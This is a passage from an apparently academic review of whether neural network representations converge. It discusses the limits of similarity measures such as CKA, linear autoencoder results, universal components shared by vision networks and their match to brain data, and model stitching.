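Even a perfect measurement of similarity would not determine which differences between representations matter. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that researchers have not agreed on what representations are supposed to converge to. Yao, Li and Liu argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) that a claim of convergence must specify which transformations leave a representation the same before anyone can assess it.

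Suppose a layer represents three inputs as (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2). The second input is the nearest neighbour of the first. If we multiply the first coordinate by three and divide the corresponding weights in the next layer by three, the network's outputs stay exactly the same, but the third input becomes the nearest neighbour of the first. Nearest-neighbour similarity and CKA are both unaffected by rotations and uniform changes of scale, but this stretch changes both.

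Shi and colleagues prove that training can produce such differences. They study a linear autoencoder, a network that uses only weighted sums to compress its input and then reconstruct it. Under idealised training, two runs from different random weights almost surely end with a CKA below 1. More data does not fix this, but weight decay does, because it favours one set of distances over the others. Two runs can therefore look different because of a training setting that has no effect on the best achievable reconstruction.

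A measure that ignored every reversible linear transformation would solve this problem but create another. Yao and colleagues cite a result that such a measure cannot distinguish two representations if they have at least as many dimensions as there are inputs and neither contains redundant inputs, because some linear map will turn one exactly into the other. With 1,024 captions and vectors of 4,096 numbers, convergence in this sense would be almost guaranteed. Flexible alignment maps have a similar problem, but here the map can be linear and the cause is too few inputs.

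The choice of inputs also matters because two models may have similar representations for one set of inputs but not for another. Similarity on Wikipedia captions does not show that the models would also have similar representations for legal contracts or computer code.

### Dimensions shared by vision networks

*Universal Dimensions of Visual Representation* (Chen and Bonner, 2024) provides positive evidence of a different kind. Chen and Bonner divided each layer's activity into principal components and scored each component separately, rather than giving each pair of networks a single score. The score measured how well a weighted sum of another network's activations predicted the component, with the weights fitted on some images and tested on others. A component's universality was its average score across the other networks, from about 0 (found in no other network) to 1 (found in all of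 them).

Researchers examined over 200,000 components from three sets of trained networks: 20 that differed only in their random seeds, 19 with different architectures, and nine trained on different tasks, such as classifying images or solving jigsaw puzzles. In every set, most components were specific to one network, but a small number appeared in nearly all of them. Highly universal components occurred even in the deepest layers, where they grouped images by meaning, for example into animals, food and sports.

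Chen and Bonner then compared the components with brain scans of eight people who had looked at 872 of the images. The most universal components were also by far the easiest to predict from brain activity. Reducing a network to fewer than ten of these components hardly changed its measured similarity to the brain.

The width problem does not affect these results in the same way. Accidental correlations add up in CKA, but predictions based on them usually fail on new images. The expected score for two unrelated networks is therefore about zero, however wide they are. Chen and Bonner also don't claim that similarity grows with model size, so their conclusions don't depend on a trend that width or depth could have created.

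Shuffling only tests whether two networks are related at all, so a different control is needed. Untrained networks can still be related if they process the same photographs. Chen and Bonner found that 20 untrained networks also had components in common, some present in all 20. A high universality score alone therefore does not show that training produced the shared component. Better evidence of training's effect is that the untrained networks' shared components were much less similar to brain activity than those of the trained networks.

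These results fit weak universality better than strong universality, since diverse networks share only a small core of their components. But counting components weights them equally, even though some account for far more of a network's activity than others. If the shared components are among these, the count may understate how much the networks have in common.

### Similar representations and different computations

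None of these measures shows how a network produces its representation or uses it afterwards. In modular addition, for example, MLP-Add and MLP-Concat can place the numbers on exactly the same circles, which would give their embeddings a CKA of 1 and perfect neighbour overlap. But one network then forms discs and the other forms tori. Conversely, the flip-flop networks had different geometry but very similar arrangements of fixed points.

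Model stitching comes closer to testing computation. Researchers join the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a small trainable layer, then check whether the combined network works. If it does, the later layers can use the other network's representation, at least after the trainable layer adjusts it. Huh and colleagues cite several successful examples as further support for convergence. However, the two networks' early layers may still produce their representations in different ways, and a trainable layer that is too powerful could do part of the task itself.

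Even if neighbour overlap keeps rising with scale, it will not show that larger models share circuits. A more direct test would be to replace one caption's vector with a near neighbour's at corresponding layers of two language models, and check whether their predictions change in the same way.
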